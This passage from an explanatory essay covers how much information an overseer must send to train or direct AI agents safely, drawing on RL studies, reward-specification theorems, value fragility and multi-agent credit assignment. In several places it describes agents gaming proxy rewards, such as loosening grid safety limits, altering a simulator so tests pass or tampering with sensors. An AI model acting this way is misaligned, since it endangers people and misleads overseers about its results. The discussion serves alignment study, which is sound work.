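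How much an agent learns from one reward also depends on the training method. In GRPO, a common method, the model attempts each task several times. Training then makes the attempts that scored above the group's average more likely and the others less likely. If all the attempts get the same score, the model learns nothing from that task.

| Success rate | Bits per score | Chance that eight attempts all get the same score |
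| --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 1 | 0.8% |
| 10% | 0.47 | 43% |
| 1% | 0.08 | 92% |
| 0.1% | 0.01 | 99% |

*LoRA Without Regret*, a 2025 study by the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, explains why methods of this type can't learn more about the reward than the score contains. Each update to the model is a direction multiplied by a number. The direction is the change that would make the attempt more likely, and it follows from the attempt alone. The score affects only the number, which sets how far the model moves and whether it moves towards the attempt or away from it. If that number has B possible levels, the update carries at most log₂ B bits about what the overseer rewards.

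The learning rule can also waste information. A score from 0 to 100 can carry up to 6.7 bits, but a rule that uses only whether the score beats the average takes in one bit at most. An agent may learn far more from the same attempt through other methods, such as training it to predict the results of its actions.

### One score for a long attempt

Language models read and write text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025) estimates that a model learning to predict text can gain about 3 bits from each token for most of that training. In reinforcement learning, a model may write 10,000 to a million tokens before it gets a single pass-or-fail score, which carries at most one bit. These figures are upper limits on what a model could learn, and the essay notes that a bit about success may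 be worth more than a bit about the wording of a hastily written internet comment.

A single score doesn't show where an attempt went wrong. If one step of a ten-step calculation is wrong, identifying it would take another 3.3 bits. GRPO with one final score makes all ten steps more likely or all ten less likely, so it takes many attempts to distinguish the good steps from the bad ones. Partial credit can help, and an error message or a written comment can carry far more information than any score.

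Another solution is to have a stronger model grade every token of the learner's attempts. Thinking Machines Lab's *On-Policy Distillation* contrasts this with reinforcement learning, which teaches a fixed number of bits per attempt, regardless of length. McKay's *Thinking Machines Claims 30x Cost Cut for Training AI Models* reports that the method reached 70 percent on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition in 1,800 hours of processor time instead of 17,920. But the method needs a teacher that can already do the task. *Beyond GRPO and On-Policy Distillation* (Xu, Sang and colleagues, 2026) therefore recommends single scores for models that can discover better behaviour, and token-by-token teaching for passing that behaviour on to a smaller model.

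More feedback can also give an agent more information about the wrong thing. Gernitis, in *Does LoRA Rank Requirement Scale with Reward Density?*, trained a small model that initially solved 37.5 percent of a set of mathematics problems. Training it with one correctness score per answer raised this to 52 percent, but training it instead with a teacher's score on every token raised it to only 43 percent, because the model was learning to resemble the teacher rather than to answer correctly.

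Scores for each reasoning step did worst. A model scored how plausible each step looked without access to the answer, and these scores were added together, so more steps could earn more reward. Accuracy rose to 48 percent, then fell to zero as the model being trained filled all its output space with steps and stopped giving answers.

### Thirteen parameters

Capable models can improve a lot with very little information. Developers can freeze a model's parameters and train an adapter, a small set of extra parameters that modifies the model's calculations. Llama-3.1-8B has 8 billion parameters, and its smallest standard adapter has about 3 million. When Thinking Machines Lab trained models with rewards on mathematics problems, training an adapter of this size worked as well as training all the parameters. The lab had expected this because about 10,000 problems with 32 attempts each supply at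 most 320,000 bits, which 3 million parameters can easily store.

Gernitis found that the smallest adapter matched full training with all three kinds of feedback, including feedback on every token. If the number of bits determined how large an adapter must be, feedback on every token should have required a larger one. But with only 1,600 attempts per run, even that feedback may not have contained enough bits to fill the smallest adapter.

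Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) went much further in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which has 7.6 billion parameters, on GSM8K, a collection of school mathematics problems, using only 13 trainable parameters. Each of the 13 adjusts many parts of the model at once, in a pattern fixed before training. Together they take up 26 bytes, or 208 bits.

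| Parameters trained | Accuracy after training with rewards | Accuracy after training on worked solutions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 76% | 76% |
| 13 | 91% | 83% |
| 120 | 95% | 84% |

Training with rewards took about 90,000 attempts, so the scores carried at most 90,000 bits, and what the model learned from them fits into 208 bits, or 26 bytes. As with prices, the final message is much shorter than the communication needed to find it. An overseer could send those 26 bytes to any number of copies of the same model, but they would be useless to a different model.

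The size of the gain depends on the test conditions. In an experiment by Morris and colleagues with harder training problems and another prompt format, the untrained model scored 88.2 percent on GSM8K, and training 13 parameters raised that to only 91.8 percent. Averaged over six mathematics tests, however, accuracy rose from 40.3 to 50.1 percent, about two thirds of the improvement from training all 7.6 billion parameters. Llama models needed roughly ten times as many parameters as Qwen models to reach the same performance. The researchers tested only mathematics.

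Worked solutions teach the model much less here than rewards do, although they contain more information. At about one bit per token, a 200-token solution carries about 200 bits, but most of them concern its wording, and the model can't distinguish the ones that matter for getting the answer right. A pass-or-fail score carries at most one bit, all of it about success. Morris and colleagues suggest that this is why a small update has room for what a model learns from rewards but not for what it learns from solutions. Counting bits alone misses this difference, but it does explain why rewards work badly on a model that rarely succeeds, and why nobody would try to teach a model English from pass-or-fail scores alone.

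Rewards may need so few bits because they mainly select among abilities that the model already has. Picking one of 1,000 existing approaches to a problem takes only ten bits. Morris and colleagues suspect that the model already had the knowledge for GSM8K and that training changed its style, for instance by making it write longer solutions. The model that Gernitis trained fits this explanation. Before training, it solved 30 percent of problems in one try and 53.5 percent when given four tries. After training with one score per answer, it solved about 52 percent of a smaller set of problems in one try.

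### Rewards by coin flip

If rewards select abilities a model already has, even meaningless rewards might sometimes improve its performance. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of training with unreliable scores, reports that random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy on the MATH-500 test by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 for correct rewards. Llama and OLMo models gained little or got worse.

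Some of the Qwen model's improvement may have come from memory. When given the first 60 percent of each MATH-500 problem, it reconstructed the rest 54.6 percent of the time, compared with 3.8 percent for Llama-3.1-8B. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) found that training with rewards for wrong answers helped Qwen models retrieve memorised text, but did not have this effect on Llama or OLMo. An overseer who looked only at the test results might have concluded that the rewards were teaching the model mathematics.

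In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) generated new arithmetic problems so the models couldn't recall the answers. They flipped a fair coin to decide whether to reward each attempt. They proved that such rewards carry no information about which answers are correct. The training never uses the answer key, so two runs with the same coin flips and other random choices but different keys would produce exactly the same model.

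They tried this on versions of the language model OLMo-2 saved at different points in its original training. After 34 billion tokens of text, neither correct nor random rewards helped. After 3,896 billion, correct rewards raised accuracy by an average of 79.5 points from 2.5 percent, but random rewards raised it by only 4.3. After 5 billion more tokens, from a mixture that included school mathematics, random rewards raised accuracy by an average of 26.8 points from 13.5 percent. This gain came from four of the eight runs, which reached 59 to 77.5 percent. Random rewards remained unreliable, and in one later version they lowered average accuracy by 11.8 points.

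Part of the explanation is the model itself. Mao and colleagues trained the two later versions on the same attempts, with the same random rewards. When the attempts came from the more advanced version, that version gained an average of 13.7 points and the other gained 2.9.

The prompt matters too. When the researchers replaced the arithmetic problems with random tokens but kept the instruction to solve a mathematics problem and show the reasoning, the best run still rose from 20.5 to 68.5 percent on real problems. Without the instruction, no run got above 23 percent. The instruction provided information that the coin flips could not, namely which of its abilities the model should use.

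It is still unclear why coin-flip rewards help at all. Their effects on the model cancel out on average, but a model that is already close to a useful behaviour may reach it by chance and keep it. This supports the idea that training can bring out existing abilities, but correct rewards still matter. The version that gained 79.5 points from correct rewards and 4.3 from random ones clearly needed to learn which answers were right.

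An overseer can also choose among finished models. Mao and colleagues proved that picking one of N runs adds at most log₂ N bits of information about the correct answers, or three bits for eight runs. In their experiment, the best of eight runs reached 77.5 percent accuracy, compared with an average of 40.3 percent. The number of bits doesn't limit the gain in accuracy, because one bit is enough to pick a perfect model over a useless one.

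Bits matter more directly when an agent starts out not knowing which option is best. *On Bits and Bandits* (Shufaro, Merlis and colleagues, 2024) considers an agent that chooses among K options in each of T rounds and can gather at most R bits of information. In the worst case, the reward it misses by not always choosing the best option is at least proportional to √(TK log₂ K / R). Quadrupling the bits halves this minimum loss. With no information, the loss grows in proportion to the number of rounds. A capable language model is usually far from this worst case because its earlier training has made most bad options unlikely.

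### When people are the judges

For many tasks, no program can check the answer, so developers ask people which of two answers is better and train a model to predict their choices. If people can't see a difference between the answers and choose at random, the developer learns nothing from their choices about what they value, even though the formula for pass-or-fail scores gives each choice a full bit because both results are equally likely.

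Xing (2026), in *Attention-Limited Reward Learning*, describes this with a simple model. Let Δ be how much better answer 1 is than answer 2 in the person's own considered judgement. The probability of choosing answer 1 is

1 / (1 + e^−(η + βΔ)).

Here β measures how much attention the person pays to the difference, and η is a bias unrelated to that difference, such as a habit of picking the longer answer.

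Suppose instead that Δ is equally likely to be 1 or −1. With β = 1, people choose the better answer 73 percent of the time, and each choice gives 0.16 bits of information about which answer is better. With β = 0.1, they choose it 52.5 percent of the time, and each choice gives only 0.0018 bits. Xing's formula implies that finding the better answer with at most a 5 percent chance of error takes at least 4 choices when β = 1 and at least 325 when β = 0.1.

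More choices can't always solve the problem. People also choose the better answer 52.5 percent of the time if they pay full attention (β = 1) but the difference between the answers is only 0.1. From the choices alone, a developer can't distinguish a small difference from a large one that people overlook. Xing calls the first kind of comparison "hard because close" and the second "hard because hidden". A comparison between a correct answer and one that reads well but contains a subtle, dangerous error is of the second kind, and the usual training method would treat the flawed answer as almost as good as the correct one.

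Uneven attention can even reverse a ranking. Suppose A is better than B, B is better than C, and people make the following choices:

| Comparison | Share choosing the better answer |
| --- | --- |
| A against B | 60% |
| A against C | 60% |
| B against C | 88% |

In every comparison, a majority chooses the better answer. But the usual method, which gives each answer a single score and fits the scores to all the choices at once, ranks B above A. B's lopsided win over C raises its score more than its narrow loss to A lowers it.

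Xing looked for signs of this in 15,001 votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from different language models. Inconsistencies that no single set of scores can reproduce made up 4.2 percent of the variation in the votes, compared with 2.5 percent expected from chance. Inattention could produce this pattern, but so could combining votes from people with different tastes or on different questions. The effect was small, a loss of only about 0.003 bits per vote.

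If inattention is the problem, helping people see the difference between the options can do more than collecting more votes. When attention is low, the information in each choice grows with the square of β, so doubling people's attention provides about as much information as asking four times as many people.

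## How much must an overseer say to make a goal safe to pursue?

A 26-byte message was enough to improve a language model's mathematics, where a program can check whether each answer is right. An overseer who puts an agent in charge of a power grid has to describe the goal more fully, because a capable agent will look for whatever scores highest under the description, including outcomes the overseer never considered. Marklund and colleagues proved that such a description needs a minimum number of bits. Under the conditions of their theorem, a very capable agent given fewer bits does worse on average than one that acts without knowing anything.

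In the model, an outcome is everything that happens, such as the full record of a grid's sensor readings, repairs and blackouts. The true reward assigns each outcome a number between −1 and 1 according to how much the overseer likes it. The overseer must write a k-bit message before learning which outcomes the agent will be able to bring about. The agent, which knows its environment thoroughly, then builds a proxy reward from the message and maximises it.

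Suppose an agent's proxy reward depends on the number of outages and on passing simulated tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, which happen when a sensor reading crosses a safety limit. The agent can therefore reduce the count by loosening the limits, and modify the simulator so that the tests still pass. Both changes make a catastrophic blackout more likely. The overseer can forbid these two tricks once it has thought of them, but it can't list all the others.

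### Two kinds of ignorance

To define a catastrophe, Marklund and colleagues compare two agents that know nothing about what the overseer wants.

One follows an uninformed policy, so its actions don't depend on the environment either. A humanoid robot controlled by an untrained neural network falls over and lies there, which is useless but harmless. The contemporary value is the best average true reward that an uninformed policy can achieve. In the grid example, it is the value of the grid as people run it today, because an agent acting at random would struggle even to get a code change accepted.

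The other agent knows its environment thoroughly and maximises an uninformed reward, such as the output of an untrained network that turns camera images into scores. It might rearrange the world to produce the highest-scoring images, and people may not recognise the result. In the paper, the best average true reward from doing this is called the primordial value and is expected to be close to zero.

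The safety threshold lies between these two values, and an average true reward below it counts as catastrophic. Even worse results are possible, but the paper covers agents that pursue something irrelevant, not agents that aim for harm.

### Millions of bits or trillions

An outcome's attainability is the highest probability with which an agent that knows its environment can bring it about, averaged over the environments it might face. Let p be the attainability of the most attainable outcome, V the safety threshold, and b the primordial value plus half the standard deviation of the true reward in that case. Theorem 1 states that the agent can reach the threshold only if

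k ≥ (1/p) × [V log₂(V/b) + (1 − V) log₂((1 − V)/(1 − b))].

With V = 0.5 and b = 0.01, the part in square brackets is 2.33 bits. This is the information needed to pick a safe outcome often enough. If one outcome in 100 is safe, picking a safe one every time takes 6.6 bits, and picking one half the time takes less.

The factor 1/p appears because the agent may be unable to reach the outcome the overseer named. If each safe outcome has a probability p of one in a million of being attainable, the agent has to go through about a million, on average, to find one it can reach. The message needs enough information for all these alternatives.

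| Highest attainability | Minimum bits if b = 0.01 | Minimum bits if b = 0.0001 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 in 2 | 4.7 | 11.3 |
| 1 in a million | 2.3 million | 5.6 million |
| 1 in a trillion | 2.3 trillion | 5.6 trillion |

The minimum an overseer must communicate depends far more on attainability than on how rare safe outcomes are. Lowering b by a factor of 100 raises the minimum from 2.3 million bits to 5.6 million, while lowering attainability by the same factor raises it to 230 million.

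Whether an overseer can feasibly send the minimum therefore depends on a number that nobody has measured. An overseer could easily send 2.3 million bits, about 290 kilobytes, or the text of a short novel. But 2.3 trillion bits would fill a million such novels. A reward model with 7.6 billion 16-bit parameters holds only 122 billion bits, so it couldn't contain that much information however many examples it was trained on.

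The theorem counts the bits needed to pick out *some* safe outcome, not the bits needed to describe one in full. Marklund and colleagues suggest that, for a coding agent, specifying one outcome might take terabytes and the message might have to cover millions or billions of outcomes. For the first factor alone to reach a terabyte, however, safe outcomes would have to be so rare that the chance of picking one at random had trillions of zeros after the decimal point.

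### Why the bits multiply

The paper explains the theorem with a simple case. Suppose each outcome has a 1 percent chance of being safe and a one-in-a-million chance of being attainable, and all these chances are independent. Safe outcomes have a true reward of 1, and unsafe outcomes have a true reward of 0.

1. Sort the outcomes at random into a million groups, then pick one group at random and make only its outcomes attainable. Each outcome still has a one-in-a-million chance of being attainable.
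2. The agent will choose the outcome with the highest proxy reward in the attainable group. The overseer doesn't know which group that will be, so the proxy reward has to work across all of them.
3. Without any information, the top outcome in a group would be safe 1 percent of the time. Raising this to 50 percent takes at least 2.33 bits about that group.
4. Knowing which outcomes are safe in one group reveals nothing about the others, so the bits add up to at least 2.33 million.

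The overseer can't reach the same average with fewer bits by concentrating on some groups and neglecting others. Letting the length of the message vary with the goal lowers the minimum average length by only about 23 bits.

### When outcomes resemble one another

Step 4 fails for any goal people actually have. Someone who objects to one blackout will object to similar ones, so an agent can learn about many outcomes from a single example.

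Marklund and colleagues partly allow for this in Theorem 2, which sorts outcomes into kinds. The overseer values all outcomes of one kind equally, its values for different kinds are independent, and the agent knows the kinds in advance. The formula stays the same, except that p is now the attainability of the most attainable kind.

Suppose a kind contains 1,000 outcomes, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance of being attainable, and let p be the chance that the agent can attain at least one of them. If the outcomes are independent, p is 63 percent, so 1/p falls from 1,000 for a single outcome to 1.6 for the whole kind. If the outcomes are always attainable together or not at all, 1/p stays at 1,000.

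The paper argues that generalisation won't save much because similar outcomes are about equally attainable, and the calculation supporting this assumes the second case. That assumption seems reasonable for outcomes that differ only in small details, but not for a broad kind of outcome, such as "the grid runs about as well as it does now". The theorem also assumes that what the overseer wants gives no clue about what the agent can bring about, but people often want things they already know to be possible. If an agent could keep the grid running normally in nine environments out of ten, the minimum would be only 2.6 bits.

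Such a low minimum doesn't prove that three bits are enough. An agent could tamper with the sensors so that the grid only appears to run normally, and the overseer would have to convey that this outcome is of a different kind from a grid that really does run normally. Theorem 2 doesn't count this information because it assumes that the agent already knows the kinds.

### Goals that can change, and rewards for actions

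The overseer in the simple case needs millions of bits only because it has to write the message in advance. If the agent explored first and reported which group it could reach, naming a safe outcome in that group would take about seven bits. Marklund and colleagues suggest several ways to update a goal during use. The overseer can give feedback as it watches the agent, and the agent can ask about outcomes it is unsure of or learn from its environment what the overseer wants. They leave open when these updates would prevent a catastrophe. The updates work only if the agent reports its options honestly and the overseer can recognise the dangerous ones.

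The theorem also applies only when the overseer rewards results. An overseer can instead reward actions, for example by training an agent to imitate human grid operators. Such an agent would loosen the safety limits only if the operators did. But it would be mostly limited to what people already know how to do, whereas an overseer can reward a cure for cancer without knowing how to find one. Many current systems don't fit either description neatly, because developers train them with rewards and then freeze their parameters. These systems don't explicitly maximise a reward in use, and the paper leaves the question of when they are safe to future work.

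### How complicated are human values?

The idea that a safe goal needs a long description is much older than this theorem. Yudkowsky (2007), in *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes*, imagines a device that produces any outcome its user can describe. The user's mother is trapped in a burning building, so the user asks for her to be as far from its centre as possible. The gas main explodes and hurls her body into the air. If the user rules out explosions, she falls from a window and breaks her neck. Each correction excludes one bad outcome, but the user also cares about her health, her state of mind and much else that the description leaves out. Yudkowsky concludes that "there is no safe wish smaller than an entire human morality", which would take a long but finite message to describe.

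Arbital's *Complexity of value*, an article on a reference site about AI alignment, adds that values may be fragile. Suppose an exact description of a worthwhile life takes 1,000 bytes. An AI that has only 950 of those bytes might achieve none of the value rather than 95 percent of it, for instance because the missing 50 specified that someone must be conscious and experience that life.

The 1,000 bytes are only an illustration, but they point to a limit on Marklund and colleagues' result. If everything the overseer wants follows from an 8,000-bit description, sending that description is always enough, whatever the agent can attain. The minimum can reach 2.3 million bits only if the overseer's values can't be described in fewer. Independent rewards guarantee this because each new outcome adds new information. Human judgements about different outcomes have common causes, so their full description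 could be much shorter, though its actual length is unknown.

Even a short description may have to be almost perfect. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with two trains and two railway switches. People value the four possible settings at 0.9, 0.7, 0.4 and 0, and the last one causes a crash. A proxy can match the first three values but assign the crash a 1, which would lead a strong optimiser to cause it. If people consider no outcome perfect, a proxy can be this harmful while being wrong about only one outcome. With 20 switches, there are more than a million settings, so a proxy could be right about 99.9999 percent of them and still be catastrophic.

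This proves that such proxies exist, but it doesn't show that training is likely to produce one. Many mistakes would be harmless, such as rating the crash at 0.2 instead of 0. People are also often fully satisfied with many different outcomes. Cross and colleagues show that a catastrophic proxy must then be wrong about every one of those outcomes and at least one other.

### Pointing to what a model already knows

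The main reply to these arguments is that a model trained on human writing has already learned a great deal about what people want, so the overseer may only need to point to it. Picking out one of a million concepts takes just 20 bits. This is consistent with Theorem 1 if the training text counts as part of the message, because people have then already sent much of the message through their writing.

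Children seem to learn words in a similar way. Wentworth and Lorell (2025) note in *Natural Latents* that babies can learn a word from a handful of examples, so they must have almost entirely worked out its possible meanings before they hear it. *Dialectics for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) likewise describes sharing a concept as sending a small seed, which grows into the intended concept because both sides experience the same world.

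Wentworth and Lorell also proved when one agent's concept is guaranteed to translate into another's. Suppose two agents make the same predictions about two parts of the world, and each has concepts that account for everything the parts have in common. The first agent's concept is guaranteed to translate if it can be worked out from either part alone. For example, two distant portions of a gas at equilibrium have the same temperature, and once we know it, the details of one portion reveal nothing more about the other. Without further assumptions, no other kind of concept is guaranteed to translate. It is much less clear that "an acceptable risk of a blackout" meets the condition, since it may be impossible to infer from any one part of the grid or of people's behaviour.

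In *Alignment By Default*, Wentworth (2020) gave about a 70 percent chance that models trained to predict the world would contain a simple representation of human values. Even if they did, Wentworth gave only a 10 to 20 percent chance that training on human feedback would make a system pursue those values. Wentworth has since narrowed the first claim to the things people value, and is less sure that models would represent the values themselves.

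Feedback shows what raters approve of, which usually matches what people want but sometimes doesn't. Suppose the two differ in one example out of 10,000. A set of 1,000 random examples then has a 90 percent chance of containing no difference, in which case the model can't learn from the feedback which of the two to pursue. Where they do differ, the ratings favor what raters approve of over what people want. Wentworth hopes feedback might be good enough to lead the model to human values but too noisy for it to learn the raters' mistakes, and concedes that this middle ground may not exist.

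The discovery that language models understand people well also doesn't refute the older argument. In a 2024 preface, Yudkowsky explains that the argument was about how much information it takes to make an AI *want* the right thing, not whether an AI could predict what people value.

Some evidence suggests that training on text supplies usable goals, but not necessarily the right ones. The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes a proof that a general reward can be calculated from any language model trained to predict text. The proof treats the text as near-optimal demonstrations by experts, although people also write lies, insults and bad advice. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) found that reward models built on Llama and Gemma had different value biases, which came from the underlying language models. The differences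 persisted in newly trained reward models, even after controlling for the source and amount of data. An overseer may therefore have to use part of its message to correct biases the model already has.

### Reading a reward as evidence

An agent can also learn more from the same message if it considers why the overseer wrote it. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) treats a reward as evidence about what its designer wants rather than a definition of it. The agent in the paper assumes that designers tend to write rewards that produce good behaviour in the environment they have in mind.

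In one test on simulated maps, the designer rewards a robot with 1 for reaching a target and 0.1 for dirt, and penalises it by 0.2 for grass, but forgets that lava might exist. The training maps contain no lava, while 5 percent of each test map is lava. A robot that maximises the reward literally may drive through it. The new agent considers other rewards the designer might have intended that would have produced the same behaviour on the training maps, including one with a heavy penalty for lava. It plans for the worst case among these rewards, so it goes around the lava.

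This caution greatly reduced the number of runs that hit lava when the agent could observe the terrain's features directly. It worked less well when the designer based the reward on labels from a program that classified everything as dirt, grass or target, because the agent had the harder task of finding a reward on the raw observations that matched behaviour planned with those labels. An agent that avoids everything unfamiliar will also avoid unexpected things that are valuable, such as a pot of gold. It also can't infer the right goal if that goal isn't among the possibilities it considers.

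Interpreting the message more cleverly, as *Inverse Reward Design* does, is not enough to avoid the limit in Theorem 1. Marklund and colleagues' proof already allows the agent to replace the proxy reward with its best estimate of the true reward. This can only improve the average result, but the minimum number of bits stays the same. The lava maps are easier because they have only a few kinds of terrain, each with the same value everywhere, and the robot can usually find a familiar route.

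The designer can also give the agent more evidence about the goal by writing a separate reward for each of several environments. In *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018), the agent infers a common goal from all of these rewards. This was easier for designers and led to better performance than writing one reward for every environment at once.

### Why a weaker optimiser can do better

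An overseer who can send only a few bits can still benefit from an agent that doesn't pursue the proxy reward too hard. *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, 2022) tested nine flawed proxy rewards in four environments. With some of these rewards, the true reward fell as the agents became more capable, sometimes suddenly.

Marklund and colleagues' Theorem 3, which they call Goldilocks' Law, shows that limiting how strongly the agent optimises can help. The agent starts by choosing at random among the best uninformed policies, then shifts towards those with a higher proxy reward. The optimisation pressure, λ, determines how far it shifts. If some of the initial policies are better than others, then for any number of bits, however small, there is a proxy reward and a level of pressure that beat the contemporary value.

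Suppose the agent has 1,000 policies that look equally good before it learns about its environment. Of these, 500 have a true reward of 0.4 and a proxy reward of 0, and 499 have a true reward of 0.6 and a proxy reward of 1. The last policy exploits a loophole and has a true reward of 0 and a proxy reward of 2. The agent chooses each policy with probability proportional to e^(λ × proxy reward).

| Optimisation pressure λ | Chance of choosing the loophole | Average true reward |
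| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.1% | 0.50 |
| 2 | 1.3% | 0.57 |
| 5 | 23% | 0.46 |
| 10 | 98% | 0.01 |

A little pressure helps because it moves the agent from the 500 mediocre policies to the 499 better ones, but more pressure makes it concentrate on the loophole.

Developers already limit this pressure when they keep a language model close to its original behaviour during training, or stop training early. Cross and colleagues recommend designs such as quantilizers, which choose at random from a top share of the options instead of always taking the best one. In this example, choosing from the top half gives an average true reward of 0.599, higher than any result in the table. Choosing from the top 1 percent gives 0.54, and choosing from the top 0.1 percent gives 0, because only the loophole is left. To set the limit well, the overseer needs a rough estimate of how common such loopholes are,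 and Theorem 3 doesn't provide that estimate.

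## How does the burden grow with the number of agents?

An overseer that has described a goal to one agent can send the same description to a thousand others, and one price can direct any number of agents. Suppose the computing centre grows to 12,000 hours and 3,000 agents, a thousand with each of the numbers 10, 8 and 6. A price of 4 still produces the best split, so the overseer's announcement is as short as it was for three agents.

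The price stays short as agents are added because each agent already knows what an hour is worth to it, and the others affect it only by making hours scarce, which the price measures. An overseer that must set different bundle prices for each agent has to write a separate list for each one. The burden also grows when agents have to work out from a joint result what their own actions are worth, or have to agree before they act.

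### Learning from a team score

Suppose N agents each choose at random between two actions. One action adds a point to the team's score and the other adds nothing, but the agents don't know which is which. Each agent sees only its own action and the team's total.

An agent's own choice changes the total by 1, while the other agents' choices add noise with a variance of (N − 1)/4. To estimate its own effect, the agent can compare the average total after each of its two actions. After m trials, the standard error of this difference is about √((N − 1)/m), so the true difference of 1 is twice the standard error when m = 4(N − 1). That is 36 trials for ten agents and about 4,000 for a thousand. All the agents can learn from the same trials.

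In *Descent-Guided Policy Gradient for Scalable Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning*, Yang and Liu (2026) measured this kind of noise in a game where agents choose among resources and share the cost of congestion. The variance of an agent's learning signal grew somewhat faster than the number of agents, from 8.9 with 5 agents to about 5,700 with 1,500.

The agents could avoid the noise by changing their actions one at a time. If the others repeat their previous actions, the change in the total is exactly one agent's effect. But this takes N + 1 trials, so the number of trials still grows with N.

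Bagnell and Ng (2005), in *On Local Rewards and Scaling Distributed Reinforcement Learning*, proved that no method can do much better if it uses only the team's score. With 1,000 agents, there are 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible combinations of right actions, so identifying the correct one takes 1,000 bits. The score has only 1,001 possible values, so each trial supplies at most about 10 bits, and the agents need at least 100 trials. Their theorem allows the agents to fall slightly short of the best score, by less than 5 percent. In the worst case, n agents then need at least

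(0.32n − 1.4) / ln(n + 1) trials.

For 100,000 traffic lights with one trial a day, this is about 2,800 days. Bagnell and Ng leave out the logarithm in their own illustration and get 100,000 days.

If each agent can see its own points, a single trial is enough for any number of agents. Suppose instead that the right action earns a point 80 percent of the time and the wrong one 20 percent, as in one of Bagnell and Ng's simulations. A standard bound shows that 50 trials are enough for 400 agents to all choose correctly with 95 percent probability, and 81 are enough for 100,000. The number rises slightly because a larger group is more likely to include an unlucky agent.

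Local rewards save time here, but they don't reduce the number of messages the overseer must send. Over 81 trials, the overseer sends 8.1 million numbers to 100,000 agents, though each agent reads only 81 of them.

Bagnell and Ng proved that the number of trials grows only with the logarithm of n in a much wider class of problems, where agents also affect their neighbours. This holds when each agent has a limited number of neighbours, the learner knows who they are, and the agents try every action in every local situation often enough. The learner uses all the local rewards to build a model of the whole system, then looks for the behaviour with the highest total reward, which can take a lot of computing. This differs from letting each agent pursue its own local reward, because an agent doing that may harm the others.

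### Paying each agent for its contribution

*Collective Intelligence for Control of Distributed Dynamical Systems* (Wolpert, Wheeler and Tumer, 1999) shows how a badly chosen local reward can harm a team. In its simulation, 168 agents each choose one of seven nights to visit a bar. A night with x agents is worth x·e^(−x/6), which is highest when x is six. The best arrangement has six agents on each of six nights and the other 132 on the seventh.

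An obvious local reward divides each night's value among its visitors. An agent on a crowded night then gets almost nothing, and would get 0.31 by moving to a night with six visitors. But a seventh visitor lowers that night's value from 2.21 to 2.18, so the move makes the team worse off.

Wolpert and colleagues instead give each agent the team's score minus what the score would have been without that agent. Moving now earns the agent −0.03, so it stays where it is. Like the VCG payments described earlier, this reward subtracts the loss an agent's presence causes the others. To calculate its reward, an agent needs to know only how many others came on the same night.

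With this reward, the agents reached the best arrangement. They also reached it when each received the team's score, but that took more than 30 times as long, about 6,500 weeks. In another version, where only one night had any value, it took 5 times as long. When the agents instead divided each night's value, they spread out over all seven nights and the result got worse over time.

Subtracting the score the group would get without the agent removes all the noise if the agents' contributions simply add up. When agents interact, others' choices still affect the difference, and Yang and Liu argue that the remaining noise grows with the number of agents. Their solution requires the overseer to know more, because it uses an engineering model to calculate a desirable state, such as a balanced load on the servers. Each agent then learns whether its action moved the system towards that state. The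 variance of this guidance levelled off at about 2 from 100 agents onward, and groups of up to 1,500 came close to their final performance within ten rounds of training on average. The method works only if moving towards the calculated state improves the result.

### Teams of language models

Developers who train several language models as a team face the same problem. Suppose two agents each answer a question, a router picks agent 1's answer 80 percent of the time, and the overseer grades only the chosen answer. If both answers are right, agent 1 contributes nothing, because the team would succeed without it. Rewarding whichever agent the router picks would still give agent 1 an average reward of 0.8. *Marginal-Contribution Policy Gradients under Filtered Feedback for Multi-Agent LLMs* (Ben-Gal and Tong, 2026) proves that this rule trains each agent to take reward from the others as well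 as to improve the team.

They compared rewards on school mathematics problems. To estimate an agent's contribution, they had to guess whether ungraded answers were right, so they counted how many other answers gave the same number. With three agents, the shared reward did about as well as rewards based on contribution. With nine, agents trained on their estimated contribution beat those trained on the shared reward in 24 of 30 comparisons. The agents trained on estimated contribution didn't clearly beat agents rewarded only when picked, but the router in this test picked at random, which removes the bias of that rule.

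Estimating contributions can also add noise. In the three-agent experiments, one estimate produced 15 times as much noise as the shared reward after training, while the exact contribution would have produced about half as much. The estimate is noisy because it divides by the router's probability of picking an answer, which becomes tiny once the router is confident.

When agents work in sequence, an early agent's message affects the team's reward both directly and by changing what later agents do. *COSAC* (Deshmukh, Subramanian and colleagues, 2026) estimates both effects without needing more rewards. It fits a model in which each agent's action adds its own amount to the team's reward, then uses the agents themselves to simulate how later ones would have responded to a different action. In a simple test problem with 16 agents, its estimates of each agent's credit had 30 times less squared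 error than using the shared reward. The method is less suitable when the value of one agent's work depends on another's, though adding terms for pairs of agents can help.

Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *The Trace Is the State*, replace one message and rerun everything that follows. If n alternative messages share B reruns, the noise in each message's estimated credit has variance

σ²n² / (B(n − 1)),

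where σ² measures how much the result varies when the message stays the same. The number of agents doesn't appear in the formula, but each decision needs its own reruns. Dividing eight reruns among five decisions leaves fewer than two for each, which is too few to compare even two alternatives. The overseer therefore has to pay for more reruns as the team grows. The method also requires a complete record of everything the later agents read.

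Removing an agent's message is riskier than replacing it. *Multi-Modal Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Radiology Report Generation* (2026) describes a team in which several agents each report on a region of a scan and another combines their reports. It found that rewarding each agent by the difference its removal made gave slightly worse reports than a shared reward. With a regional report missing, the combining agent received an unusual input, so the difference partly measured how well it handled that input.

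### How much communication agreement takes

Some tasks require agents to agree on an estimate, such as how likely a repair is to work. Robert Aumann proved in 1976 that two rational agents who start from the same beliefs must have equal estimates if each knows the other's current estimate, knows that the other knows this, and so on.

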